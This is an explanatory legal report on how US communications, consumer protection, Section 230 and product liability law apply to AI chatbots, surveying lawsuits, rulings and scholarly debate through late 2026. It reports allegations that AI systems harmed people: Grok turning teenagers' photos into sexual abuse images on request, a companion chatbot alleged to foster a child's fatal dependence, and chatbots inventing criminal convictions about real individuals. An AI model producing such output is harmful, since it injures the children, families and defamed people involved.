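# Applying existing US communications, consumer protection and product liability law to AI chatbots

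## Which existing laws are being applied to chatbots, and how do they work?

A chatbot is a program that uses a large language model to reply to a user's messages. The term covers both general assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and companion characters, which play a friend or partner over many conversations. About half of American adults and 64% of teenagers use chatbots, according to a 2026 Pew survey reported in the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *AI Chatbots* (2026).

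The United States has no general statute on artificial intelligence. Users who believe a chatbot harmed them, and officials who want to restrain the companies, therefore rely on laws that legislators and judges made for telephone companies, power tools, dubious medicines and early websites. In June 2025, the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* reported that Congress had given no agency broad authority over AI. This was still true in late November 2026, when Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) released a letter complaining that the Senate was moving too slowly. At that point, a spokesperson for the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, was still promising comprehensive legislation for the Congress that convenes in January 2027 (Giella, 2026).

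Narrower bills have mostly stalled. One that would extend children's privacy protection to teenagers under 17 passed the Senate unanimously in March 2026 but then stalled in the House, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Children's Online Privacy in 2026* (2026). Another, which would let people sue over sexual deepfakes of themselves, passed the Senate in January, but the House had not taken it up by mid-November, according to Mollenkamp's *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (2026). Presidents have addressed some of these issues through executive orders, but those direct federal agencies and give injured users no right to sue.

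An agency has only the powers a legislature has granted it, and a private plaintiff needs a cause of action, meaning a legally recognised ground for suing. Where no statute specifically covers chatbots, older statutes supply both, often in deliberately broad language. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, wrote in its announcement of *How Existing Laws Apply to AI Chatbots for Kids and Teens* that "[t]here is no AI exemption in the law." *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes how state attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the states, have turned to consumer protection, licensing, privacy and advertising laws.

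The debate over whether existing law suits new technology predates chatbots. Atkinson and Morrison trace it in *Unsettled Law* (2024) to a 1996 talk in which the federal judge Frank Easterbrook mocked the idea of a special law of cyberspace as a "law of the horse". He argued for improving general rules and applying them to new technology. The law professor Lawrence Lessig replied in 1999 that some technologies change enough to justify an exception. Atkinson and Morrison grant that letting courts adapt existing rules brings predictability and stability. They also point out that cars eventually needed rules on speeding and intersections that nobody had written for horses, and that in copyright, courts in different places may reach different answers on similar facts.

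### How a chatbot produces output

Several of the legal disputes depend on who contributed what to a chatbot's output (the text, images or voice it generates), so it helps to know how a chatbot produces that output.

A company first trains a model on a huge body of text, most of it written by other people. The model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text from the pieces before it. After each round, software adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that produce its predictions, to reduce the error. Atkinson and Morrison estimate that leading models are trained on trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) and have billions to trillions of parameters. The company then trains the model further on examples and ratings of good answers, which determines much of the chatbot's manner, including what it refuses and how readily it agrees with the user.

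When someone types a message to a chatbot, the company normally places hidden instructions before it. These describe the chatbot's role and the subjects it should avoid. On some companion services, another user has written the character's description. Earlier turns of the conversation follow the instructions, and if the chatbot can search the web, software adds text from the pages it fetches. The model uses all this text to calculate a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, appends it, and repeats this until the reply is complete. The company may also run a filter that blocks certain replies.

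Unlike traditional software, a chatbot may give different answers to the same question. Nobody at the company reads its replies before users do.

Suppose a user asks whether a local plumber has a criminal record, and the chatbot falsely answers that he was convicted of fraud. The chatbot may have copied the claim from a newspaper page it had just retrieved. The user may have introduced it in a prompt ("I heard he was convicted of fraud, tell me more"). Or the model may have generated a plausible sentence that appears in no document. The case for holding the company responsible depends on where the claim came from, even though the plumber's injury is the same.

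The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* explains why it is hard to say who the speaker of a chatbot's output is. The user cannot be the only speaker, because the prompt does not determine the reply. Treating the chatbot as the only speaker is also awkward, because its reply depends on the prompt and on text written by other people. The article also describes work by law professors Margot Kaminski and Meg Leta Jones, who compare attributing output to the tool, the user or the developer and argue that each choice serves different values. In their view, engineering alone will not settle the question.

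Who contributed what to a chatbot's output matters more under some laws than others. It is central to Section 230, which protects online services from certain claims over information that someone else provided. It matters less when a state accuses a company of false advertising, because the company wrote the advertisement. Wiretap and children's privacy laws focus on information going from the user to the company, so the important questions are what the user typed, who received it, and with whose permission.

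### The laws and their original targets

The oldest of the statutes is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act of 1914, which Congress passed to police unfair competition between businesses. It did not at first protect customers directly. In 1931 the Supreme Court threw out an FTC order against the seller of an "obesity cure" because the agency had not shown harm to competitors. Congress responded in 1938 by amending Section 5 of the Act to also forbid "unfair or deceptive acts or practices." Most states passed their own versions, the state consumer protection acts, in the 1960s and 1970s.

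The Communications Act of 1934 created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to regulate radio and interstate telephone and telegraph service. The act's telephone provisions borrow the idea of a common carrier from railroad regulation. A common carrier must serve everyone on equal terms. In 1996, Congress added a separate category, the information service, for services that generate, store or transform information. The FCC does not regulate these as common carriers.

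Wiretap law followed the spread of cheap listening devices. California passed its Invasion of Privacy Act in 1967. Congress passed a federal wiretap statute covering telephone calls and spoken conversation in 1968, and extended it to email and other electronic communications in the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 was aimed more narrowly at automated sales calls.

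Two of these statutes date from the early commercial web. Section 230 (1996) responded to a New York ruling that an online service was liable as a publisher for its users' posts because it moderated its message boards. Fortune (2025) compares the resulting treatment of online services to that of telephone companies, as neutral hosts rather than publishers. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) addressed websites that collected personal information from children under 13.

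Judges created product liability law, which has no single founding statute. Until the middle of the twentieth century, an injured buyer usually had to prove that the manufacturer had been careless or had broken a promise made in a sale. In 1963 the California Supreme Court held the maker of a home power tool liable for a defect without proof of carelessness, after a piece of wood flew out of the tool and struck its owner, William Greenman, in the head. Two years later the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and lawyers, put a similar rule into its influential summary of the law of injuries, and most states adopted some version of the rule.

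The table below summarises each law. Section 230 is the only one that provides a defence instead of creating a duty.

| Law | Whom it covers | Conduct it reaches | Who may enforce it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 5, FTC Act (1914, 1938) | Most businesses; not banks, most nonprofits, or common carriers acting as such | Unfair competition; unfair or deceptive practices | FTC only | Orders and injunctions; civil penalties mainly for breaking an earlier order or a rule |
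| State consumer protection acts (mostly 1960s–70s) | Businesses dealing with the state's consumers | Deceptive and, in many states, unfair practices | Attorney general; often consumers too | Civil penalties, injunctions, refunds; damages in private suits |
| Communications Act, common carrier provisions (1934) | Telephone companies and other common carriers | Unreasonable charges or practices; unjust discrimination | FCC; injured customers | FCC orders and fines; damages |
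| California Invasion of Privacy Act (1967) | Anyone who taps or records private communications | Interception, or recording of confidential conversations, without consent from all parties | Prosecutors; people whose communications were taken | Criminal penalties; $5,000 per violation or triple the actual loss, whichever is more |
| Federal wiretap law (1968, updated 1986) | Anyone who intercepts communications | Intentional interception, generally where no party consents | Justice Department; people affected | Criminal penalties; damages, which may be $10,000 or more without proof of loss |
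| Telephone Consumer Protection Act (1991) | Callers to US telephones | Calls with an artificial or prerecorded voice, and some autodialed calls, without consent | FCC; states; people called | $500 per call, up to $1,500 if willful; FCC fines |
| Section 230 (1996) | Providers and users of online services | None; it bars treating them as publisher or speaker of another's information | Defendants raise it | The claim fails |
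| COPPA (1998) | Online services aimed at children under 13, or that know a user is under 13 | Collecting children's personal information without notice and parental consent | FTC; states | Civil penalties, injunctions; damages that states recover for residents |
| Product liability (from the 1960s) | Makers and commercial sellers of products | Selling a product with a manufacturing flaw, a design defect or inadequate warnings that causes injury | Injured people and their families | Damages, sometimes including punitive damages |

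Lawyers rarely rely on just one of these laws. When Arkansas sued OpenAI in October 2026, it combined deception claims with negligence, public nuisance, defective design and a state law on children's privacy, as Zweifel-Keegan describes in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*.

### Agencies, courts and the stages of a case

Federal law applies throughout the country, while state law varies from one state to the next. Federal law displaces state law that conflicts with it, a rule called preemption. Federal courts often hear claims under state law, for instance when the two sides come from different states and enough money is at stake, and they then apply the state's rules. A federal judge may therefore decide whether a chatbot is a product under Florida or California law.

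Agencies such as the FTC and FCC investigate companies, bring enforcement cases and issue some binding rules under authority from Congress. Opening an investigation does not mean an agency has found a violation. In 2025 the FTC sent information orders about companion products to Google, Character.AI, Meta, Snapchat and OpenAI (VanDruff, Schneider and Cahill, 2026, *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal and Legislative Scrutiny*). These orders require companies to answer questions but do not accuse them of wrongdoing. On October 14, 2026, the FTC reportedly sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are closer to subpoenas. On the same day, eight attorneys general, including Arkansas's, sued OpenAI in their own state courts (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The states still have to prove the allegations in their complaints.

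Many agency cases end in a consent order, a settlement that binds the company but sets no court precedent, because no judge decides whether the agency read its statute correctly. The company typically admits no wrongdoing. A consent order therefore shows how an agency interprets the law and what one company would accept to close the case. A company that breaks an FTC order can face civil penalties.

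A civil penalty is money that a violator pays to the government without a criminal conviction, while damages go to the injured person. Some statutes also set an amount per violation for private plaintiffs, which can matter more than the size of any one person's loss. At $500 a call, ten thousand unlawful calls come to $5 million.

In a private lawsuit, the first serious test is usually the motion to dismiss, a request by the company to end the case at the start. The court assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and considers only whether the law could provide a remedy on those facts. For example, parents might allege that a company designed a chatbot to foster dependence and that their child died as a result. If the judge denies the motion, the parents have not yet proved either claim, but they can go on to discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and let its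 witnesses answer questions under oath. The company can then seek summary judgment, arguing that the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. If the case continues, it can go to trial and then to appeal.

Most court rulings on chatbots by December 2026 came at the dismissal stage, and most came from trial judges. Other judges may follow or ignore a trial judge's decision, because only an appeals court's rulings bind the courts below it.

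Some disputes never reach court because the user agreed to private arbitration by accepting the service's terms. Mollenkamp reported that at a Senate hearing in November 2026 on the gaming platform Roblox, Senator Josh Hawley complained that such terms keep child victims out of court. He and Senator Richard Durbin have proposed banning them in cases of online harm to minors. The terms don't bind an attorney general who sues for the state, because the state hasn't agreed to them.

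## Does Section 230 protect the company behind a chatbot?

Most people expect a chatbot company to raise Section 230 as a defence, because where it applies the claim fails, however serious the injury. No American appeals court appears to have decided whether it covers a chatbot's own output. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a law firm's guide, still treats the question as one of first impression. The statute's wording and the nearest rulings suggest that a company is fairly safe when its chatbot passes on someone else's statement, but exposed when the model makes one up. It is less clear whether Section 230 covers paraphrase and summary, which make up much of what chatbots do.

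### The statute and the courts' test

Subsection (c)(1), the operative sentence of Section 230, bars courts from treating any "provider or user of an interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider" (full text at GovInfo). Subsection (f)(3) defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of information offered online.

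Most of the argument about chatbots depends on the words "another" and "in part". A newspaper's website is protected for a reader's comment, because another person provided it, but not for the paper's own article. Because responsibility can be partial, one statement can have several providers, and a company that helped to create it isn't protected just because somebody else helped too.

Where Section 230 applies, it protects a service even after someone tells the service that a post is false. That rule comes from *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals ruling that most other courts followed. Section 230 has exceptions for federal criminal law, intellectual property, communications privacy law and, since 2018, some sex-trafficking claims.

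Courts usually ask three questions, in a form that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, set out in *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009). The first is whether the defendant provides or uses an interactive computer service. Almost any website or app qualifies, and a chatbot available over the internet probably does too. The statutory definition also covers software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content".

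Courts next ask whether the claim treats the defendant as a publisher or speaker. They look at the duty the defendant allegedly broke, not the label on the claim. If the defendant could have met that duty only by reviewing, editing or removing information, the claim treats it as a publisher. Defamation claims always do this, but a claim that a company broke a promise or built a dangerous feature may not.

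The last question is whether someone else provided the information. Courts decide this with the material contribution test, which comes from the Ninth Circuit's 2008 decision in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*. Roommates.com matched people with spare rooms to people who needed one. To use the site, people had to answer menu questions about their sex, sexual orientation and children, and the site used the answers to decide who saw which listings. Fair housing groups sued for discrimination. The court held that Section 230 did not protect the company for the compulsory questions or the filtering, but did protect it for an open comments box in which some users had volunteered discriminatory preferences.

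The court's formula was that a service helps to develop unlawful content if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality". Offering people "neutral tools" is not enough. If someone types "white roommate" into an ordinary search engine, the search engine has added nothing to whatever is unlawful about the search. Nor does ordinary editing count. But the judges gave the example of an editor who deletes the word "not" from a message that somebody "did not steal the artwork". The editor has then turned an innocent message into a libel, and answers for it. (Roommates.com won in the end. In 2012 the same court held that the housing law did not reach the choice of a roommate.)

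In *Section 230 Preempts Predator Access Claims Against Apple, Snap, and Verizon*, the law professor Eric Goldman calls "neutral tools" an oxymoron and objects to the idea that Section 230 protects only passive conduits. His objection matters for chatbots because a system that composes sentences is not passive. A language model might still count as neutral, though, if neutrality means only that the software works the same way for everyone.

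### One accusation in three versions

In the earlier example, a chatbot falsely describes a plumber as a convicted fraudster, and he sues the company for defamation. The company provides an interactive service, and a defamation claim treats it as a publisher, so whether Section 230 protects it depends on who provided the accusation.

Suppose the chatbot searched the web and copied a sentence word for word from a local news page: "A jury convicted him of fraud in 2019." The newspaper provided that sentence. The company chose to display it, but Section 230 covers that choice because deciding what to display is part of publishing. The company should win, as Google does when a search result shows an extract from a libellous page.

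Suppose the chatbot paraphrased the page: "According to local reporting, he has a fraud conviction." The accusation still comes from the newspaper, although the model worded it. Under the *Roommates.com* test, the company has added nothing to what makes the statement unlawful, and the statute expressly covers tools that "digest" content. Older cases also help the company. In *Marshall's Locksmith v. Google* (2019), a federal appeals court protected Google when it turned scam locksmiths' false addresses into pins on a map. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), another protected Google when an automatically shortened search result joined the end of one court listing to a man's name in the next, so that he seemed to be in a case about indecency with a child.

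The answer changes if the paraphrase is inaccurate. If the newspaper reported that a jury acquitted the plumber and the chatbot reports a conviction, the model has in effect deleted the "not" from "not guilty". The company could cite *O'Kroley*, but the software in that case only removed text from the page and added no words of its own.

Finally, suppose there was no page, and the model made up the conviction in response to a neutral question. The people who wrote the training text wrote about plumbers and about fraud, but not about a fraud by this plumber. The company built and ran the model that combined the two, so it is hard to see who the other "information content provider" would be. The company's position improves if the user supplied the accusation, for instance by asking for an angry review that calls the plumber a convicted fraudster, because the chatbot is then closer to a word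 processor.

An injured person often can't tell these versions apart because the company has the records of what the chatbot retrieved and what the user typed. A plaintiff who alleges that no source supports the statement will therefore probably survive a motion to dismiss, and the company will have to prove otherwise later.

### Arguments over whose words they are

Justice Neil Gorsuch gave the best-known view against protection during the Supreme Court's hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google* in February 2023. He observed that artificial intelligence now generates poetry and polemics, which "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content", a list he took from the statute, and he supposed that Section 230 would not protect that. Remarks at a hearing are not binding, and the Court decided the case without interpreting Section 230.

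Christopher Cox and Senator Ron Wyden, who wrote Section 230 together as members of the House, agreed with him. They told the *Washington Post* a month later that it should not cover tools like ChatGPT. Cox pointed to the law's text, under which a company that helps create the content loses the defence. Wyden said the law was meant for sites that host and organise their users' speech. Judges give little weight to what legislators say decades afterwards, so Cox's textual argument is more useful in court.

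In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley argue that AI should not have blanket immunity, and that whether Section 230 applies in a given case depends on technical details, such as whether a system extracts passages from documents or generates text freely. They also warn that courts will be choosing which designs to reward, perhaps without noticing. In a Hoover Institution conversation about a libel suit against Google, the law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer take the firmer view that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content.

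On the other side, the lawyer Jess Miers argued in Techdirt in March 2023 that Section 230 should protect ChatGPT. She reasoned that a chatbot produces nothing until a user prompts it, and then predicts words from text that other people wrote, much as a search engine's autocomplete does. She also feared that small developers could not afford to defend every suit over a bad answer. Derek Bambauer and Mihai Surdeanu argued more cautiously for a similar conclusion in *Authorbots* (2023). They expect Section 230 to protect the makers and hosts of such services in many cases, and think this is mostly desirable, but note that users who pass the output on may run a greater legal risk than they realise.

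The argument from training text seems the weakest. People also learn to write from other people's sentences, and the law does not treat what they then write as information provided by the writers they read. Section 230 also counts anyone responsible "in part" for creating information as a provider of it, so the company can be one of several providers. The argument from the prompt is better, but it protects the company only as far as the prompt contains the harmful statement, and in the plumber's case the prompt does not contain it.

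The worry about consequences is harder to dismiss, because a company liable for every false statement its chatbot makes about a person has reason to make the chatbot say nothing about people. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped mid-response whenever it was about to print certain names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue over a false claim that he had gone to prison for bribery. Whether such blocking is a loss to public knowledge or an acceptable fix is a policy question. Some bills would settle it by amending Section 230, but none has become law so far.

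### Rulings on advertisements written by AI

The closest rulings concern advertising tools, not chatbots. Meta offers advertisers software that will alter or write their ads, and scammers have used it.

In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest sued over fraudulent investment ads on Facebook that used his name and image. Meta moved to dismiss the case under Section 230. Judge P. Casey Pitts, of the federal trial court for Northern California, refused because Forrest had alleged that Meta's own systems helped shape the ads. Pitts could not decide at the start of the case whether those systems were neutral tools, because that was a factual dispute.

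Judge Richard Seeborg of the same court went further in *Bouck v. Meta* on March 24, 2026. The plaintiffs had lost money in a pump-and-dump scheme, in which fraudsters talk up a cheap stock and then sell their own shares. The scheme drew people in through Facebook and Instagram ads. *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (Tushnet, 2026) describes one ad in which the television investor Kevin O'Leary appeared to promote a private group for stock tips. The plaintiffs alleged that Meta's generative AI had produced text and images for the ads. Seeborg held that Section 230 would not protect Meta if that were true.

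Seeborg explained this with a hypothetical, quoted in an analysis by Baran, Kim and Halberstadter of the law firm Katten. Scammers ask Meta's tool for an ad promising astronomical weekly returns. It gives them several, including one with new copy that opens with a question about being tired of living paycheck to paycheck. Seeborg wrote that the scammers "did not come up with that (patently fraudulent) language ..."

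This is a bigger step than it may look. In the hypothetical, the scammers promised impossible returns, and the tool supplied only persuasive wording. A strict reader of *Roommates.com* might say that the fraud lay in the promise, so the tool contributed nothing material. Baran and her colleagues similarly object that the tool works the same way whether or not the advertiser is honest, which is what neutrality used to mean. They also point out that Seeborg could have stopped at material contribution, but instead accepted that the ads could be Meta's own creation. That matters to damages suits, because someone who helps another's fraud is usually liable only if they knew of it, while the maker of a false advertisement can be liable under federal law without any intent to deceive. If other judges reason as Seeborg did, even the faithful paraphrase in the plumber's case may lose Section 230 protection,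 since the model chose those words too.

*Bouck* is a weak precedent, however. It was a trial judge's ruling on a motion to dismiss, and Goldman (2026) reports in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* that the court dismissed the suit anyway in June 2026 because federal securities law preempted the claims.

On the same day in March, Seeborg decided a companion case the other way. In the Northern District of California's *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), investment advisers and brokers sued over similar ads that falsely showed them endorsing the stocks. They based their argument on how Meta's algorithms amplified the ads. According to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk*, Seeborg found the targeting tools "content neutral on their own" and dismissed the complaint, but allowed the plaintiffs to amend it.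 The law firm Finnegan suggests that they could use *Bouck* as a guide. Both cases involved Meta, the same scheme and the same judge, so the different outcomes show how much depends on what a plaintiff alleges.

A company can also use AI without creating anything that a user reads. In *Ryan v. X* (2024), a user argued that Section 230 did not cover the social network X's moderation decisions because X used AI in making them. The Northern California court rejected the argument and found no authority for it. Under that reasoning, a filter that deletes posts keeps its protection even if a language model runs it.

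### The split over recommendation algorithms

Between writing content and merely storing it lies the business of choosing what each person sees, and here the appeals courts disagree.

*Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) arose from the death of ten-year-old Nylah Anderson, who tried a "Blackout Challenge" that TikTok's feed had shown her. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania and neighbouring states, revived her mother's suit after a trial judge had dismissed it. The court relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a Supreme Court decision from a few weeks earlier that treated a platform's curation of posts as its own expression. The Third Circuit reasoned that if the feed is TikTok's own expression, it is not information provided by another.

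The Fourth Circuit rejected a similar theory in *M.P. v. Meta* in February 2025. The daughter of a pastor killed in the 2015 shooting at a Black church in Charleston alleged that Facebook's algorithm had helped radicalise the gunman. The court upheld the dismissal of her suit, comparing the arrangement of posts to a newspaper editor's choices, and the Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal. In July 2025, in *Patterson v. Meta*, a New York appeals court ordered the dismissal of suits by families of the victims of the 2022 supermarket shooting in Buffalo. According to Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), the court warned that the *Anderson* approach would expose platforms to practically unlimited liability for what other people post.

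The split matters less for chatbots than the attention to it suggests. Even under *M.P.* and *Patterson*, Section 230 protects a platform for arranging material that somebody else wrote, and nobody else wrote an accusation that a chatbot invented. The split would matter for AI search, where the software chooses which pages to quote to which person. A company sued over a badly chosen quotation could lose a Section 230 defense in Philadelphia that would succeed in Richmond.

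### Claims about design

Plaintiffs can also avoid the question of who provided the information by bringing a claim that does not treat the company as a publisher.

*Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) is the model for a design claim that avoids Section 230. Snapchat had a filter that printed the user's speed over a photo or video, and many young users wrongly believed that the app would reward them for passing 100 miles an hour. Three young men died in Wisconsin when their car ran off the road at well over that speed, shortly after one of them had opened the filter. Their parents sued Snap for negligent design. The Ninth Circuit reversed the dismissal because Snap could have met its duty to design a reasonably safe product without reviewing or removing any messages, and because the parents' case did not depend on what anyone had posted.

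Lawyers have since taken this argument to a jury. In the Los Angeles litigation over social media and young people's mental health, the companies sought summary judgment, partly on Section 230 grounds. On November 5, 2025, the judge rejected Meta's contention that the claims were really about the content users saw (*Christina Arlington Smith v. TikTok Inc*, Los Angeles County Superior Court, 2025). She sent three cases to trial (Atkins, 2025, *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*). In March 2026 a jury found against Meta and Google in a young woman's case. Meta then asked the judge to throw out the verdict under Section 230, arguing that the plaintiff was addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*.

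A Massachusetts judge had made much the same distinction in *Massachusetts v. Meta*, the state's suit over Instagram features that it says keep children hooked. In October 2024 he refused to dismiss the case, reasoning that the state was challenging Meta's own design and statements about safety. Meta took the Section 230 question to the state's highest court.

Framing a claim as a design claim does not always avoid Section 230. In *Doe v. Snap* (October 2025), a Delaware court dismissed a family's suit against Snap, Apple and Verizon over sexual material that a predator had created. The judge found that the negligence, failure-to-warn and design-defect claims were all based on letting his material circulate. The useful test is whether the company could fix the alleged fault without moderating anyone else's content. Snap could remove a speed filter without doing so, but stopping a predator's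 messages would require it to police messages.

Meta's best argument against design claims is that the harm came from other people's posts. A chatbot company can't readily make that argument, because a user who becomes dependent on a companion character has been reading the output of the company's own model. If someone else wrote the character's description, the company has some basis for the argument, but only for harm that the description caused. The limits of this defense help explain why the best-known chatbot suit, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, went ahead in 2025 on the chatbot's design and foreseeable dangers.

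### Libel by chatbot

A defamation claim should be the clearest test of Section 230, since it always treats the defendant as a publisher. So far, courts have decided the reported cases on other grounds.

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit about gun regulation, and it replied that the suit accused a radio host named Mark Walters of embezzlement. Walters had nothing to do with the suit. The journalist soon worked out that the answer was false and published nothing. In May 2025 a Georgia trial judge granted OpenAI summary judgment on ordinary defamation grounds. The judge found that, given ChatGPT's warnings and what the journalist knew, no reasonable reader would have taken the answer as fact. The judge also found that Walters had not shown negligence, or the "actual malice" (knowledge that a statement is false, or reckless disregard for whether it is)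 that public figures must prove.

OpenAI won *Walters* on the evidence, after discovery, so the case is less help to defendants at an earlier stage of a suit. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in Delaware over 22 statements that he attributes to its AI tools between August and October 2025, including accusations of sexual assault and invented criminal convictions. For the purposes of its motion to dismiss, Google accepted that AI output can be defamatory, and it did not claim that any of the statements was true. It relied on *Walters* and argued that Starbuck had not adequately alleged publication, actual malice or damages. In July 2026 Judge Adams denied the motion in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. She found that *Walters* was not relevant because Google's disclaimers were not yet in evidence. Her opinion does not mention Section 230.

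Some of the allegations that got Starbuck past this stage have weak support. He alleges that the false statements reached 2,843,917 people, a number he got from Google's AI itself. A language model ordinarily cannot know how many people saw an answer, and Google objected that a tool he accuses of constant falsehood is an unreliable source. Adams allowed the allegation because Delaware law requires only that a claim be possible at this stage, not that it be likely, but she acknowledged that proving who received the statements may be difficult.

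The warnings that Starbuck's lawyers sent to Google's legal department on July 31 and August 12, 2025 are better evidence, because the first of the 22 statements dates from August 14. Such letters can help to show that a company knew its system was producing falsehoods and did nothing, but under *Zeran* they would not matter if Section 230 applied. This may be the most practical difference the statute makes for people whom chatbots libel.

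Notice is also central to *Keene v. Google*, a federal case in Illinois. James Keene, a former FBI operative, alleges that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, falsely described him as serving life for murdering three women. He says that he complained in May 2025, that Google privately apologised, and that further false statements appeared as late as September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that Google relied on its disclaimer that AI may make mistakes, and that in September the judge let part of the case proceed because the parties disputed whether the disclaimer had appeared. The claims remain unproven.

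Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar contractor, brought a suit that resembles the invented version of the plumber's case. The company says a Google AI Overview reported that the state attorney general had sued it, when no such lawsuit existed, and that none of the pages the Overview cited mentioned one. It filed in state court in March 2025 and Google moved the case to federal court, as Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models* recounts. So far as published reports show, no judge has ruled on whether Section 230 covers the Overview.

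In mid-2026 the Munich Regional Court, where Section 230 does not apply, ruled on almost the same facts and issued a temporary injunction against Google on behalf of two local publishers. Someone had searched for one of them together with a German word for a fraud scheme, and the AI Overview linked the publishers to scams. According to the judgment, as described in Techdirt's *Liability stories*, the system had confused them with other, disreputable firms and drawn connections that appeared in none of the linked sources. The judges called the summary Google's own statement. Google replied that users could check the links, but the judges said the chance to disprove a statement does not normally excuse whoever made it. Each breach of the injunction could cost Google up to €250,000, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*. Google said on June 12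 that it would appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*).

The Munich ruling is preliminary and has no force in the United States. But the German judges had no trouble deciding whether the summary was Google's own content or somebody else's, which is close to the question a US court would face under Section 230.

### The Grok image cases

The lawsuits over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, may be the first to make courts decide whether Section 230 protects the company behind a chatbot. Users gave Grok photographs of real people and asked for sexualised versions. Three Tennessee teenagers sued in March 2026, alleging that Grok had turned photos of them into child sexual abuse material. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, described their case as a possible test of Section 230.

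These cases are harder than the plumber's because the user asks for something unlawful, which gives a chatbot company its best facts for arguing that the prompt, not the model, provided the content. xAI has already taken a version of that position. In July 2026 it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make abuse images. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, noted that xAI was then facing suits that blame the company. But the user supplied a request and an ordinary photograph, and the model made the picture, so on Seeborg's reasoning in *Bouck*, xAI provided the content.

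The published rulings so far are about where and when to hear the cases. A federal judge in California declined to pause one proposed class action or move it to Texas (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*), while a separate New York suit is being transferred there. Virginia and Oregon sued in November 2026 over what the companies had told consumers about Grok's safeguards (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). Section 230 is less likely to apply to such claims because they concern the company's own statements.

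### Why companies rarely raise the defence

OpenAI and Google have fought libel cases on disclaimers and malice, which is odd if Section 230 could end these suits at the start. The companies have said little about this choice, so their reasons have to be inferred from the cases.

The Section 230 defence looks weak in the cases plaintiffs tend to bring, because they sue over accusations that appear nowhere else, and those are the hardest to attribute to another provider. Losing on it would also be expensive beyond the case at hand. A ruling that AI summaries are Google's own speech would affect every search that shows one, whereas losing an argument over a disclaimer would affect only that disclaimer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that he did not think Section 230 was the right framework for his company's products.

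Companies also want free speech protection for chatbot output, but claiming the output as their own expression weakens their Section 230 argument that it is someone else's information. They have also done reasonably well under ordinary law, as *Walters* shows. Quinn Emanuel adds that plaintiffs have framed their claims around design and duty of care, which makes Section 230 less relevant.

Since August 2026 the defence has also been less useful in California, where most of the large AI companies have their headquarters. Meta had appealed immediately when a trial judge refused to dismiss claims by states and others over young people's use of its platforms. In *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Nguyen, 2026), a Ninth Circuit panel dismissed the appeals for lack of jurisdiction. In the panel's view, Section 230 is a defence to liability rather than the immunity from being sued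 that companies had long thought it was, so a company that loses the argument early must normally wait for a final judgment before it can appeal. Sophia Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that smaller services will have to pay for long lawsuits that the statute should have ended, and will take down users' speech to avoid them. Her concern is with hosts of other people's speech, but the ruling also means that chatbot companies, whose Section 230 defence is uncertain, normally can't get an early ruling on it from an appeals court.

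Section 230 may protect some businesses that use a chatbot better than it protects the model's maker. A shop that puts another company's chatbot on its website could argue that the model's maker provided the false answer. Read literally, "another information content provider" could include OpenAI. The shop would still have to account for the instructions it wrote for the chatbot, and if those shaped the false answer, it is partly responsible.

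## Is a chatbot a "product" whose maker is liable for defects?

A plaintiff who gets past Section 230 still needs a legal claim, which for deaths and injuries is usually product liability. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed such claims against the maker of a companion chatbot, but only for defects in the app, not for the ideas in its messages. The case settled before trial. No jury appears to have decided yet whether a chatbot is defective. In most pending cases, proving that the chatbot caused the harm will probably be harder than proving that it is a product.

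### Strict liability, negligence and defects

To win a negligence claim, a plaintiff must show that the company owed a duty of care, that it did less than a reasonable company would have done, and that this caused the injury. Under strict liability, the seller is liable if the product was defective when it left the seller and the defect caused the injury, however careful the seller was. Judges have justified this rule mainly by arguing that a manufacturer can prevent defects more easily than a buyer can, and can spread the cost of the remaining injuries over all its customers.

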